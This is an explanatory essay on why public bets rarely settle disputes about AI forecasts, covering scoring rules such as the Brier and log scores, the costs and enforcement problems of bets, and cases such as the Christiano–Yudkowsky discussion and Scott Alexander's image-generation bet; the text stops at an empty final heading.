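# Why public bets rarely settle disputes about AI forecasts, and what holds forecasters to account instead

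## What a bet on AI is supposed to do, and how forecasts are scored

In a bet on AI, two people who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence write down an event and a date, and one pays the other depending on whether the event has happened by then. The event may be a benchmark score, a rate of economic growth, or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A small group of economists has for decades urged people to bet on their public claims about subjects from the weather to unemployment, and people who argue about AI now hear the same advice.

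The advice to bet responds to a complaint about vague public commentary. A commentator who announces that AI will transform the economy within a few years, or that progress is about to stall, hasn't named a quantity or a date. If nothing much happens, the commentator can stretch "a few years" and loses nothing by being wrong. *This is how to settle public debates* (World Economic Forum, 2016) makes the same complaint about pundits in general, and gives the example of one who says unemployment will remain high "for years" without saying how many. Two people who bet on unemployment have to agree on a figure. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Tyler Cowen, a colleague at George Mason University, and won when the American rate dropped to 4.9%.

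### The case for betting, and an early worry

The best-known slogan for betting came out of a quarrel over the 2012 US presidential election. Nate Silver, who published forecasts at the New York Times, gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election, and later 80.9%. The television host Joe Scarborough called Silver a partisan "joke" and said the race was even. Silver offered to bet $1,000 on Obama, then $2,000, with the money to go to the American Red Cross, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*. The newspaper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, thought the offer was inappropriate for a Times journalist.

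The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Betting costs people more when they don't believe what they say, so willingness to bet is a signal of honest belief. Sullivan had worried that the wager would make Silver look like a partisan with an interest in the result. Tabarrok replied that a forecaster who trusts a model should accept either side of a bet at the model's odds. The side could be chosen by coin flip, and the newspaper could bet part of Silver's salary on it and keep the side secret until after the election. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (July 2013), Tabarrok added that betting should also reduce the amount of bullshit, because people who may have to bet think harder and speak more precisely.

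This works most easily for people who already publish numbers. Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* asked what anyone could do with a pundit who says only that Obama can win by making the case for activist government. Someone would first have to add conditions and odds to that claim, as they would to most of what people say about AI on television.

Robin Hanson, also an economist, had given betting a larger role two decades earlier. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, argued that academia rewards people more for being popular and telling a good story than for being right. He proposed markets in which people bet on disputed scientific questions, with the going odds published as the current state of expert opinion. Scientists would back their claims with at least token bets, which would put their disagreements on record in numbers, and someone would keep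 statistics on how well each scientist did. Hanson's example was Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed during his lifetime. Wegener could have offered a small bet at 1-4 odds, which amounts to claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents would have had to let those odds stand or bet money to move them, rather than rely on ridicule alone.

Caplan treats betting as a duty. In *The most profound way I changed my mind* (Econlib, 2016), he credits Hanson with converting him and calls people who will not bet "knaves". Under his norm, a speaker who does not want to bet on a statement may retract it. In *The Silence of the Bets* (Bet On It), Caplan explains that betting is meant to separate thinkers who measure their words from those who exaggerate and then claim that events have proved them right. He thinks the second group is so much larger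 that it drowns out the first.

Cowen objected to a duty to bet on one's views in March 2009, after Paul Krugman declined to bet with a fellow economist, Greg Mankiw. In Marginal Revolution's *Must you bet your views?* (2009), Cowen feared that such a duty would become "a tax upon ideas". A blogger who comments on hundreds of topics might face hundreds of challengers, and should be free to turn them all down. In a second Marginal Revolution post (2009), Cowen added that very few of the scientists who did the world the most good bet publicly, and that earning a reputation for truth-seeking is also a way of standing behind one's views. Farrell (2009), in *Cheap Talk*, was torn, holding that commentators who help to start a war should answer for their errors, but that commentators also supply new ideas, which may stop coming if speaking becomes expensive.

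In his 2009 reply on Econlib, Caplan first said that a betting norm taxes false ideas, then that it also taxes thinking out loud, and finally that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under constructive criticism. The last version answers much of Cowen's worry, because backing down costs no money. It does less for a writer who has more challengers than time to answer them, and little for someone who thinks a neglected idea is worth airing because it has a one-in-five chance of being true. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that personal bets tend to be at even odds, so pressure to accept them would push people toward conventional opinions. Wegener's imagined bet avoids this problem if somebody will accept its odds.

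These writers want a bet to do three separate things: reveal what people believe, punish error so that people who are often wrong lose money or standing, and end a dispute. Immanuel Kant used betting for the first purpose in a passage that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *A Bet Disconcerts Him*. In Kant's example, a man who speaks with complete assurance will bet one ducat on his opinion, but when the stake is ten, he notices that he might be mistaken.

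A bet can do one of these jobs and fail at another. Hanson's paper gives the example of Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather, who bet against a bookmaker using odds from the British weather service. Over six months, Corbyn made about 25 bets a month and won 80% of them. The bookmaker lost money and changed its odds, but the weather service still would not take the theory seriously. Cowen lost the unemployment bet but did not give up the argument. In remarks that Caplan reproduces in Bet On It's *Betting Rules*, Cowen pointed to weak wage data and questioned Caplan's premise that labor markets return to normal quickly.

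### From odds to probabilities

The odds of a bet imply a probability. Suppose Ana risks 300 dollars to win 100 from Ben if an AI system passes an agreed test by the end of next year. If Ana gives the event probability p, the expected gain in dollars is

100p − 300(1 − p),

which is zero at p = 0.75. The implied probability is the probability at which a bet breaks even for someone who cares only about expected money. To find it, divide the amount at risk by the two stakes together, here 300/400. Ben is Ana's counterparty, the person on the other side of the bet. Ben risks 100 to win 300, and comes out ahead on average if the event has less than a 75% chance.

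If Ana puts the probability at 90% and Ben puts it at 60%, each expects to gain 60 dollars, so both would sign. But someone at 76% and someone at 99% would both take Ana's side, and each would collect the same 100 dollars for winning. Even when bettors care only about money, then, an onlooker learns only whether each one's probability is above or below 75%.

Tabarrok put the odds in Silver's model at between 3 and 4 to 1, or 75% to 80%. Silver offered even stakes, which imply a 50% chance. At those stakes, a forecaster who gives a candidate an 80.9% chance expects to gain about 62 cents for each dollar bet on that candidate, while someone who thinks the race is a toss-up expects to break even. Silver's offer was therefore a reasonable test of whether Scarborough believed the race was a toss-up, but a poor way to check whether 80.9% was the right number.

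### Calibration and discrimination

Checking a number like 80.9% takes many forecasts, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

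A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen, and vice versa. Suppose 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions about AI turn out "yes". Chen gives every question a 30% chance of "yes", which is perfectly calibrated because 30% of the events happen, but doesn't help anyone tell which ones will. Dana gives 60% to each of the 30 events that happen and 40% to each of the 70 that don't. Dana's forecasts separate the two groups perfectly but are badly calibrated, because everything given 60% happens and nothing given 40% does. A reader who knew Dana's habits could correct for them by reading 60% as "almost certainly", but no correction would make Chen's forecasts distinguish between the questions, because they are all the same.

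### The Brier score and the log score

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau proposed a measure that is still in use. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked with squared errors. In its common modern form, with q for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the formula is

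Brier score = average of (q − y)² over all questions.

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the same forecaster gives 80% to a second event and it does not happen, that forecast scores 0.8² = 0.64, and the average is 0.34. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25, which is better than this forecaster did on these two questions. Chen's average over the 100 questions is 0.21 and Dana's is 0.16. The score reflects both calibration and sorting, and Dana's sorting outweighs the poor calibration. Published scores may not be directly comparable, because the version in *Scoring Rules* adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and makes the worst possible result 2 instead of 1.

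The log score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(q) if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not.

At 80%, the log score is 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. Lower is again better, though many people drop the minus sign, which makes higher better. The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a forecast of 99% gets 0.98. The log score doubles, from 2.30 to 4.61, and is infinite for a forecast of 100%. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open grades its users with the Brier score and Metaculus with the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

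Both are also proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
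= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot control the first term in the second line. The second term penalizes the distance between report and belief, and is zero only when q = p.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a tournament scored people on the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, with lower scores being better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so would expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the same person claimed 100%, they would expect a score of 0.30. The tournament would therefore encourage the overconfident talk that advocates of betting complain about.

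Suppose the two stakes in Tabarrok's coin-toss bet add up to one dollar and the odds are set at the forecaster's own probability q. The forecaster then gains y − q on one side of the bet and q − y on the other. Because a coin toss decides the side, the expected gain is zero whatever the forecaster announces, so a bad forecast costs nothing on average. The forecast does affect the spread of possible gains and losses. The expected square of the gain equals the expected Brier score, which is lowest for an honest report. The scheme would therefore reward honesty only if the forecaster dislikes risk or an opponent could choose the side.

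### Why one outcome is weak evidence

A single result cannot show that a 70% forecast was wrong, because the forecast allows for either outcome. Calibration can only be measured across a set of forecasts. One result can still shift an onlooker's trust a little. Suppose the onlooker thinks Ana's 90% and Ben's 60% are equally likely to be the right probability that an AI system passes a test. If the system passes, Ana wins the full 100 dollars, but the onlooker should raise their confidence in her number only from 50% to 60%, because it made that result just 1.5 times as probable as Ben's did.

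Caplan accepts that a single bet proves little. Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* compares one bet to a tennis match, which a lucky player can win, and a betting record to a ranking. Caplan had then won 14 bets out of 14, and the post treats such a run as near-certain proof of superior judgment. How much it proves depends on the odds of each bet. If all 14 were coin flips, luck would produce the run about once in 16,000 tries. If Caplan had picked events that everyone knew to be 90% likely, luck would produce it 23% of the time.

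Even a rough check of calibration takes a fair number of questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten independent events, between five and nine of them will happen more than 90% of the time. But if the forecaster's "70%" events actually happen only half the time, the count will still be in that range about 60% of the time. With 100 events, the calibrated forecaster should see roughly 61 to 79 happen, while the other would usually see well under 61.

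The 2012 election shows how a large set of forecasts can reveal more about a forecaster than a single bet. Obama won, so Silver would have won the bet he offered Scarborough. *2012 election predictions* later compared hundreds of predictions from about ten forecasters, using the Brier and log scores among other measures. Drew Linzer, Sam Wang and Thomas Holbrook came out best overall, and Silver looked somewhat overrated. A bet with Scarborough could not have shown this, because Linzer would have won it too. Still, hundreds of predictions about one election are not independent tests, since a late swing moves many races together. Forecasts about AI have the same weakness. If progress speeds up in every area, a person who expected it will be right about twenty benchmarks at once, and those twenty successes may be little better evidence of skill than one.

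## The cost of arranging, funding and collecting a bet

A forecaster who wanted a betting record long enough to be informative would have to build it one bet at a time. For each bet, two people have to find an event on which their predictions differ, agree on odds, set money aside or trust each other to pay, and wait for the outcome. The winner then has to collect. Every step takes time or money, and at the stakes individuals usually choose, the time and expense can easily outweigh what either side expects to gain.

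### Finding something to disagree about

In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, looked for bets about AI in an unusually well-documented discussion. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy along fairly smooth trends, so that world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Yudkowsky expected AI to have modest economic effects until some system crossed a threshold and improved very fast, probably with disastrous results. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, joined in and kept suggesting questions. According to the transcript they published, the chat on 21 September ran, with breaks, from 10:18 a.m. until almost 6 p.m. They began looking for bets after about six hours of argument over evolution, Go programs and nuclear weapons.

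Christiano told Yudkowsky to name any quantity or any yes-or-no question. He listed the economic value of language models in two, five and ten years, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the sizes of industries and the price of computing power. Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would make the same prediction about whether Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would stay on trend for three more years. At one point he said, "I don't think I know numbers." Both men also tended to start from what they thought a superforecaster would say, a superforecaster being a person with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

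People can disagree completely about the long-run outcome of AI and still agree about next year. In a second transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew one day when earlier machines had not. Someone who thinks this way has no reason to expect unusual transport statistics the year before. Their best guess is that most trends will continue until the jump comes, and Christiano's best guess was also that most trends would continue.

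A large disagreement about the next few decades can become a small one over the term of a short bet. Suppose one person sees a 50% chance of a sudden jump in AI within twenty years, another sees a 5% chance, and each assumes the chance is the same every year until the jump happens. Their probabilities for the next twelve months are then about 3.4% and 0.3%. If the year passes without a jump, an onlooker who had thought each person equally likely to be right should lower the first person's chance of being right from 50% to about 49%.

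Cotra suggested getting around this by betting on a basket of benchmarks. Yudkowsky had said that in 2015 he could not have picked out Go as the game where AI would leap ahead of trend, so a bet on any single benchmark would not capture his view. A basket can also turn small differences between forecasts into one large enough to bet on. If one person gives each of six benchmarks a 15% chance of breaking above its trend and another gives each 10%, the first puts the chance of at least one break at 62% and the second at 47%, so they could bet at even odds. This assumes that the breaks are independent, which they probably aren't. Yudkowsky doubted that he and Cotra could agree on what counts as a break. He also expected that they would both look up how often trends had broken in the past and arrive at similar numbers.

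Yudkowsky had been saying that events keep surprising people who reason like Christiano. Christiano reasonably concluded that if the two could find no question on which they differed before the end of their scenarios, neither could claim the better track record.

They found events that would count as evidence for one side. Yudkowsky said that if someone spent 10 trillion dollars training a model, or if ordinary good programmers came to earn 20 million dollars a year, the world would look much more like the one Christiano described. But Christiano was not committed to either happening soon, so Yudkowsky could lose a bet on these questions but not win one. A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing at a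 sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Yudkowsky answered that he was mainly confident the growth would not come. Before betting even at 80%, he wanted someone else's forecast of when growth might reach 7% without much help from AI. The two apparently never agreed on terms.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were left with a difference over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that this question had little bearing on their deeper disagreements, and that they had not managed to identify a disagreement on any of the more relevant questions.

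Other people have found the drafting just as laborious. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered a bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that no more than one of seven AI milestones would arrive by a given date, and they wrote detailed resolution criteria for each one. When readers complained about the choice of milestones, Matthew Barnett replied that finding good concrete bets about AI timelines was "actually really damn hard". Some readers also wanted an argument to go with the bet, but Barnett thought a norm of including one would put people off betting, because it would add many hours of writing to each offer.

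### What the hours buy

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their reputations on the olympiad. If they had bet money, a natural price would have been halfway between Christiano's probability of 8% and Yudkowsky's of 16%. Yudkowsky could have paid 120 dollars for a contract under which Christiano would owe him 1,000 dollars if an AI won gold. The contract would have been worth 160 dollars to Yudkowsky, so he would have expected to gain 40. Christiano would have expected to pay out 80 dollars, so he would also have expected to gain 40. At a halfway price, each side expects to gain half the gap between the two probabilities, multiplied by the contract's payout.

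If each man had spent ten hours on the terms, the expected reward would have been four dollars an hour, payable up to four years later. To earn 50 dollars an hour, they would have needed a 12,500-dollar contract, on which Christiano could have lost 11,000 dollars. The halfway price also treats the two sides less equally than it seems to, because on the 1,000-dollar contract Christiano would have risked 880 dollars of his own money for an expected gain of 40. If he had set that money aside for four years, his expected return would have been about 1.1% a year, which is less than many savings accounts pay.

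People who bet on AI in public are therefore unlikely to be doing it for the money. One person who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer said in the comments that they wanted to convince others they took their own beliefs seriously. Such a bettor spends hours drafting the bet in order to be believed, so a larger audience may justify the time where a larger stake would not. The time is harder to justify for someone who has no audience or whose audience is already convinced.

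### Offers that nobody takes

Many challenges to bet go unanswered. At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims made for AI, offered him a $100,000 bet. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis chose five tasks, and AI would have to manage at least three for Musk to win. The tasks included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and answering questions about a novel's plot and characters. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) describe what followed in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and others raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website. Musk had not replied by 3 June.

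In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a bet, and the investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise it to 10 million dollars. Marcus followed with an open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*. There is no public record of Musk accepting either offer.

Musk's silence is weak evidence that he did not believe his own forecast. Wadhwa and Marcus thought that he should either take the bet or admit that his statements were off-the-cuff hunches. But he may have ignored the offer because he doubted his forecast, disliked the five tasks, or saw no reason to give a critic more attention. The money could hardly have tempted him, whatever he believed. To someone with 200 billion dollars, 500,000 dollars is the same share of wealth as 25 cents is to someone with 100,000 dollars.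 Suppose an onlooker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Musk was insincere, and that he would ignore such an offer 99% of the time if insincere and 95% of the time if sincere. His silence should raise the onlooker's estimate to only about 51%.

Marcus put his own position on record, with conditions that others could inspect. But a challenger who wants a bet probably does better to challenge everyone who holds a view than only its most famous holder. Barnett and Besiroglu posted an open offer on a forum where many people expected AGI soon, and two people accepted.

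James Annan, a British climate modeller, had to approach many people in search of a bet. Richard Lindzen, an American climate sceptic, had reportedly said that he would bet on the climate being cooler in twenty years. According to Rampton, when Annan contacted him, Lindzen would accept only if Annan offered a 50-to-1 payout. At those odds, Lindzen would break even on average if the chance of cooling was one in 51, or about 2%. Seven other sceptics turned Annan down, including Piers Corbyn, who had been happy to bet on the weather against a bookmaker. A counter-offer like Lindzen's is more informative than silence because it includes a number, but people who bargain often ask for better odds than they need.

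### Money that cannot be used for anything else

Barnett and Besiroglu offered a choice of two deadlines. Someone who accepted the later one would risk 3,000 dollars to win 1,000 if at least two of the milestones arrived before 1 January 2030. These odds imply a probability of 75%. But a taker who set aside the 3,000 dollars in April 2022 would have to wait nearly eight years to end up with 4,000. Even a certain win would earn only about 3.8% a year. One commenter complained that an index fund would probably do better.

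Because of the delay, the taker needs a higher chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. If the same 3,000 dollars could earn 3% a year in a safe account, it would grow to about 3,770 by 2030, and the taker would need a 94% chance of winning to do as well on average by betting. If it could earn 7% a year, it would grow to about 5,060, and the taker would do worse by betting even if certain to win. A refusal at these odds is therefore weak evidence of whether someone's probability is above or below 75%. Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded in 2023, but nobody could have counted on that in 2022.

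In *Tamay's Shortform*, Besiroglu, posting as Tamay (2022), outlined a way for people to bet on long-term questions without committing themselves until the answer is known, and the 2022 offer included the option of a series of two-year contracts. The two sides of such a series could settle up at each renewal. Suppose Ana agrees to buy from Ben, for 30 dollars, a contract that is worth 100 if some event happens by 2036. If the price has risen to 45 dollars two years later, Ben pays Ana 15 and they start again from 45. The payments eventually add up to 70 dollars for Ana if the event happens, or 30 dollars for Ben if it doesn't, the same as in one long bet. At each stage, they only need enough cash to cover the next change in price.

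It is hard to decide who should set the 45-dollar price, because Ana gains from a higher figure and Ben from a lower one, and whoever is losing may decline to renew. *Iterative Prediction Markets* suggests letting a market set the price. Its example is a contract on whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. Buying "no" at 90% with six and a half years to go would yield only about 1.5% a year, so the essay proposes a series of annual markets in which people bet on the price in the following year's market. Traders get their money back sooner, but until the final year they are betting on other traders' opinions, which may be wrong for a long time.

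Paying interest on the stakes is a simpler solution. If both stakes in the Barnett and Besiroglu bet earned as much as they would have elsewhere, the break-even probability would return to 75% however long the bet lasted. Two large real-money prediction markets began paying interest on positions, Kalshi in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. This interest may still be less than a bettor could have earned elsewhere, because it depends on the position's current value. If a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each and the price drops to 25 cents, the trader earns interest on $250, despite having paid $500.

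Sites that use play money can also lend it generously because they issue it themselves, whereas anyone who lends real dollars for an eight-year bet has to worry about being repaid. When Manifold, a play-money prediction site, opened a market on the olympiad question, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and remarked that the bet looked like a bargain but would lock up the money for years. According to replies under Christiano's post, Manifold was then considering small interest-free loans on a user's first bet in each market, loans against the value of long-term positions, and a fee on idle balances to make locking up money less of a disadvantage.

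### Getting the loser to pay

Two people who trust each other can avoid tying up money by agreeing that the loser will pay at the end. *Long Term Bets*, by the blogger jefftk, describes three arrangements for different levels of trust: an email recording the terms, a joint account, and the Long Bets website. The email costs nothing, but the winner has to rely on the loser being willing and able to pay many years later.

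Annan's bet shows that a winner may not get paid. In 2005 he finally found two counterparties, the Russian solar physicists Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, and they bet 10,000 dollars on whether the years 2012 to 2017 would be warmer than 1998 to 2003. DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) reported that both sides had agreed to use temperature data from the US National Climatic Data Center and that the later years were clearly warmer. Annan then told E&E News, for *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, that the two physicists would not pay and that Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet for 100,000 dollars instead. In 2021 RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, reported that the money had not arrived and that the physicists had not answered an email in two years. Annan and two colleagues had also won a bet on how soon the Arctic would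 be nearly free of ice, and that was unpaid at that point too.

A moderate risk of non-payment can wipe out most of the expected gain from a bet. In the 1,000-dollar olympiad contract, Yudkowsky would pay 120 dollars at the start and stand to win a net 880. If Christiano were certain to pay up, Yudkowsky's expected gain would be 40 dollars. If there were a one-in-four chance that Christiano, having lost, would refund only the 120 dollars, the expected gain would fall to about 5 dollars. The risk matters most to people who bet on unlikely events, because they depend on collecting a large sum when they occasionally win.

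Courts offer only limited help. In Great Britain, the Gambling Act 2005 ended the rule that gambling contracts are unenforceable, but only for contracts made after the change took effect in September 2007. In the United States, the law varies by state, and many states treat private wagers as void. New York's General Obligations Law covers bets on any "unknown or contingent event" and lets a loser who has paid sue for the money back. Annan made his bet before the British change took effect, and Russian courts generally don't enforce betting claims. Even with an enforceable contract, few winners would sue in another country over 1,000 dollars.

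### Long Bets

The Long Now Foundation launched Long Bets in 2002 for people who want a third party to hold the money and judge the outcome. According to *The Rules of Long Bets*, a person pays 50 dollars to publish a prediction, which counts toward their stake if someone takes the other side. The odds are always even. If the bettors disagree about who won, or if one of them has died, the foundation decides. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, adds that each side must put up at least 200 dollars for at least two years, and that the winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice. Gwern says the charity rule keeps the site legal in the United States.

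The foundation pays for its work by keeping half of the investment growth on the stakes. Kelly, who is involved with the site, writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008) that this money covers the future cost of judging bets. The foundation's share of the total grows over time, and jefftk calculates that it reaches 41% for a thirty-year bet, assuming 2% inflation and a 4% real return.

To see whether a bettor's charity comes out ahead, suppose that one dollar invested today grows to g dollars by the deadline. If the bettor wins, the charity receives both stakes and half their growth, which comes to 1 + g for each dollar the bettor put in. If the bettor had invested the money and given it away later, the charity would have received g. The bet is worth making only if the chance of winning is greater than

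g / (1 + g).

With a return of 6% a year for ten years, g is 1.79 and the threshold is 64%. jefftk (2019) frames the question this way in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, comparing a bet with a fund that invests money already set aside for charity. Gwern is more pessimistic because he assumes that the foundation's cautious fund returns 3% a year while the stock market returns 7%. The threshold is then 54% for a two-year bet and 73% for a ten-year bet. After about 18 years it passes 100%, so even someone certain to win would do more for charity by investing. The best-known AI bet on the site, running since 2002, is between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

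Long Bets requires even odds, which excludes many disagreements about AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky could not have used it for their olympiad bet, because both thought a gold medal less likely than not and neither would have backed it at even odds. Someone who gives a neglected possibility a 16% chance when everyone else gives it 8% could not use the site to bet on that difference either.

By February 2017, almost 15 years after the launch, Gwern counted 29 bets, of which nine had finished. The open bets held about 1.04 million dollars. All but 41,800 dollars of that was in one wager, in which the investor Warren Buffett backed a stock index against a selection of hedge funds. The two sides put 640,000 dollars into a US Treasury bond instead of leaving it in the foundation's usual fund. The bond would be worth a million dollars by 2012, and they later moved the proceeds into shares of Buffett's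 company. Most people who bet 200 dollars could not negotiate an arrangement like that.

Gwern also tested how easily a willing bettor could find a counterparty there. He went through the open predictions, estimated the probability of each, and found about 41 that looked worth betting against. The people who had made them accepted few or none of his offers. They had paid the 50-dollar fee to make a prediction, but they did not have to deposit a stake and could ignore any challenge.

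## Deciding who won

Two people who bet on a forecast can still disagree about what happened. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, noted that in recent papers researchers said it had not, and proposed new ways to measure it. If two people had bet on "AGI by the end of March 2026", each could have claimed the money.

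People drafting a bet can replace a word like "AGI" with something anyone can look up, such as a company's revenue or the benchmark scores in Barnett and Besiroglu's offer. This makes the bet easier to settle, but the number may change for reasons unrelated to the argument, or stay the same even though one side turns out to be right. Bettors can also keep the wording close to their real disagreement and appoint a judge to interpret it, but then the outcome depends partly on how the judge reads it.

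### Revenue thresholds and an AI crash

In May 2025, Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, bet Remmelt Ellen that the AI market would not crash by the end of 2026. Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was, which implies a probability of one in six. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

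- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

These conditions leave little to argue about, but they don't fit Ellen's opinion well. He expected a crash by 2029, three years after the bet's deadline. He thought it would most plausibly be a collapse in investment, and that AI companies might keep most of their subscription revenue. When a reader asked how this fitted a bet he could win only if revenues fell by at least half, Ellen replied that the criteria were a compromise and "rather indirect".

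Ellen had first suggested measures of investment. Abramovitch objected that interest rates or tariffs could move those, and that a small top-up might trigger a threshold on the size of a company's next funding round. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Ellen worried that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless they had to, like homeowners in a downturn. Every measure closer to Ellen's view had some flaw, so they settled on revenue. Ellen accepted that it fit his view poorly, partly because he was getting long odds.

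Ellen at first thought he had about a one-in-four chance of winning, which made the bet worth an average of $2,500 to him. Within two weeks he had lowered this to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times its threshold, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion over the same year. By the end of February 2026, both companies had almost certainly earned enough to clear their thresholds for the whole of 2026, so Ellen would have lost even if the entire industry had collapsed in the last ten months of the bet. Abramovitch asked him to pay early. Abramovitch was right about revenue, but the bet could no longer provide evidence about a collapse in investment by 2029.

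### Five pictures and three years of argument

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet in June 2022 about whether AI image generators could combine the parts of a scene correctly, an ability researchers call compositionality. If someone asks for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for example, the lipstick should be on the fox. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 kept getting such requests wrong. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would fix most of the errors. A commenter called Vitor thought the errors showed that these systems lacked any real internal model of the world, and that fixing them might require solving the whole problem of AI.

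They bet $100 on five prompts, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The generator would get ten tries at each. Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, three of the five prompts had at least one picture that was "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tested Imagen, a Google model that refused to draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, arguing that the switch to robots had made the prompt harder. Many readers objected. Surge AI, which pays people to rate AI output, then asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top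 hat. They split five to five on the llama, because some doubted that the globe behind it was a bell. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

The terms were less precise than they had looked. They did not say how many people had to accept a picture, or what to do if a model would not draw humans. The limit of ten tries also mattered. PARTI, another Google model, succeeded on two prompts but got a third right only in its eleventh picture. The test did not require reliability, because a model that succeeds with only 20% of its pictures has an 89% chance of producing at least one good picture in ten tries.

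Forecasters on Metaculus put a 90% chance on an AI winning the bet during 2023, as judged by Surge's Edwin Chen (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). They had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how fast image generators would improve. In January 2024 Surge AI passed DALL-E 3 on two prompts out of five, and the question resolved as "no". A year later, two people who tried Google's Imagen 3 scored it differently. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four out of five, while Alexander, looking at another set of pictures, gave it three.

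By the deadline, little was left to dispute. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that OpenAI's GPT-4o had succeeded on all five prompts. Gwern agreed, though he judged the basketball red only after allowing for the yellow tint of the whole picture.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disputed his suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. Marcus also asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and the model failed four times in a row.

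Those failures are good evidence against mastery, and Alexander had reported a similar failure on a harder prompt of his own. They are weaker evidence that training on the published prompts explains the result, because GPT-4o also drew a correct picture for a prompt that was not one of the five. Marcus had asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. The model had probably become better at such scenes in general but still failed on crowded or very strange ones. Gwern could rule on details such as whether a ball was red, but nobody had asked him to rule on whether the model had improved in general.

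### Ten tasks and a panel

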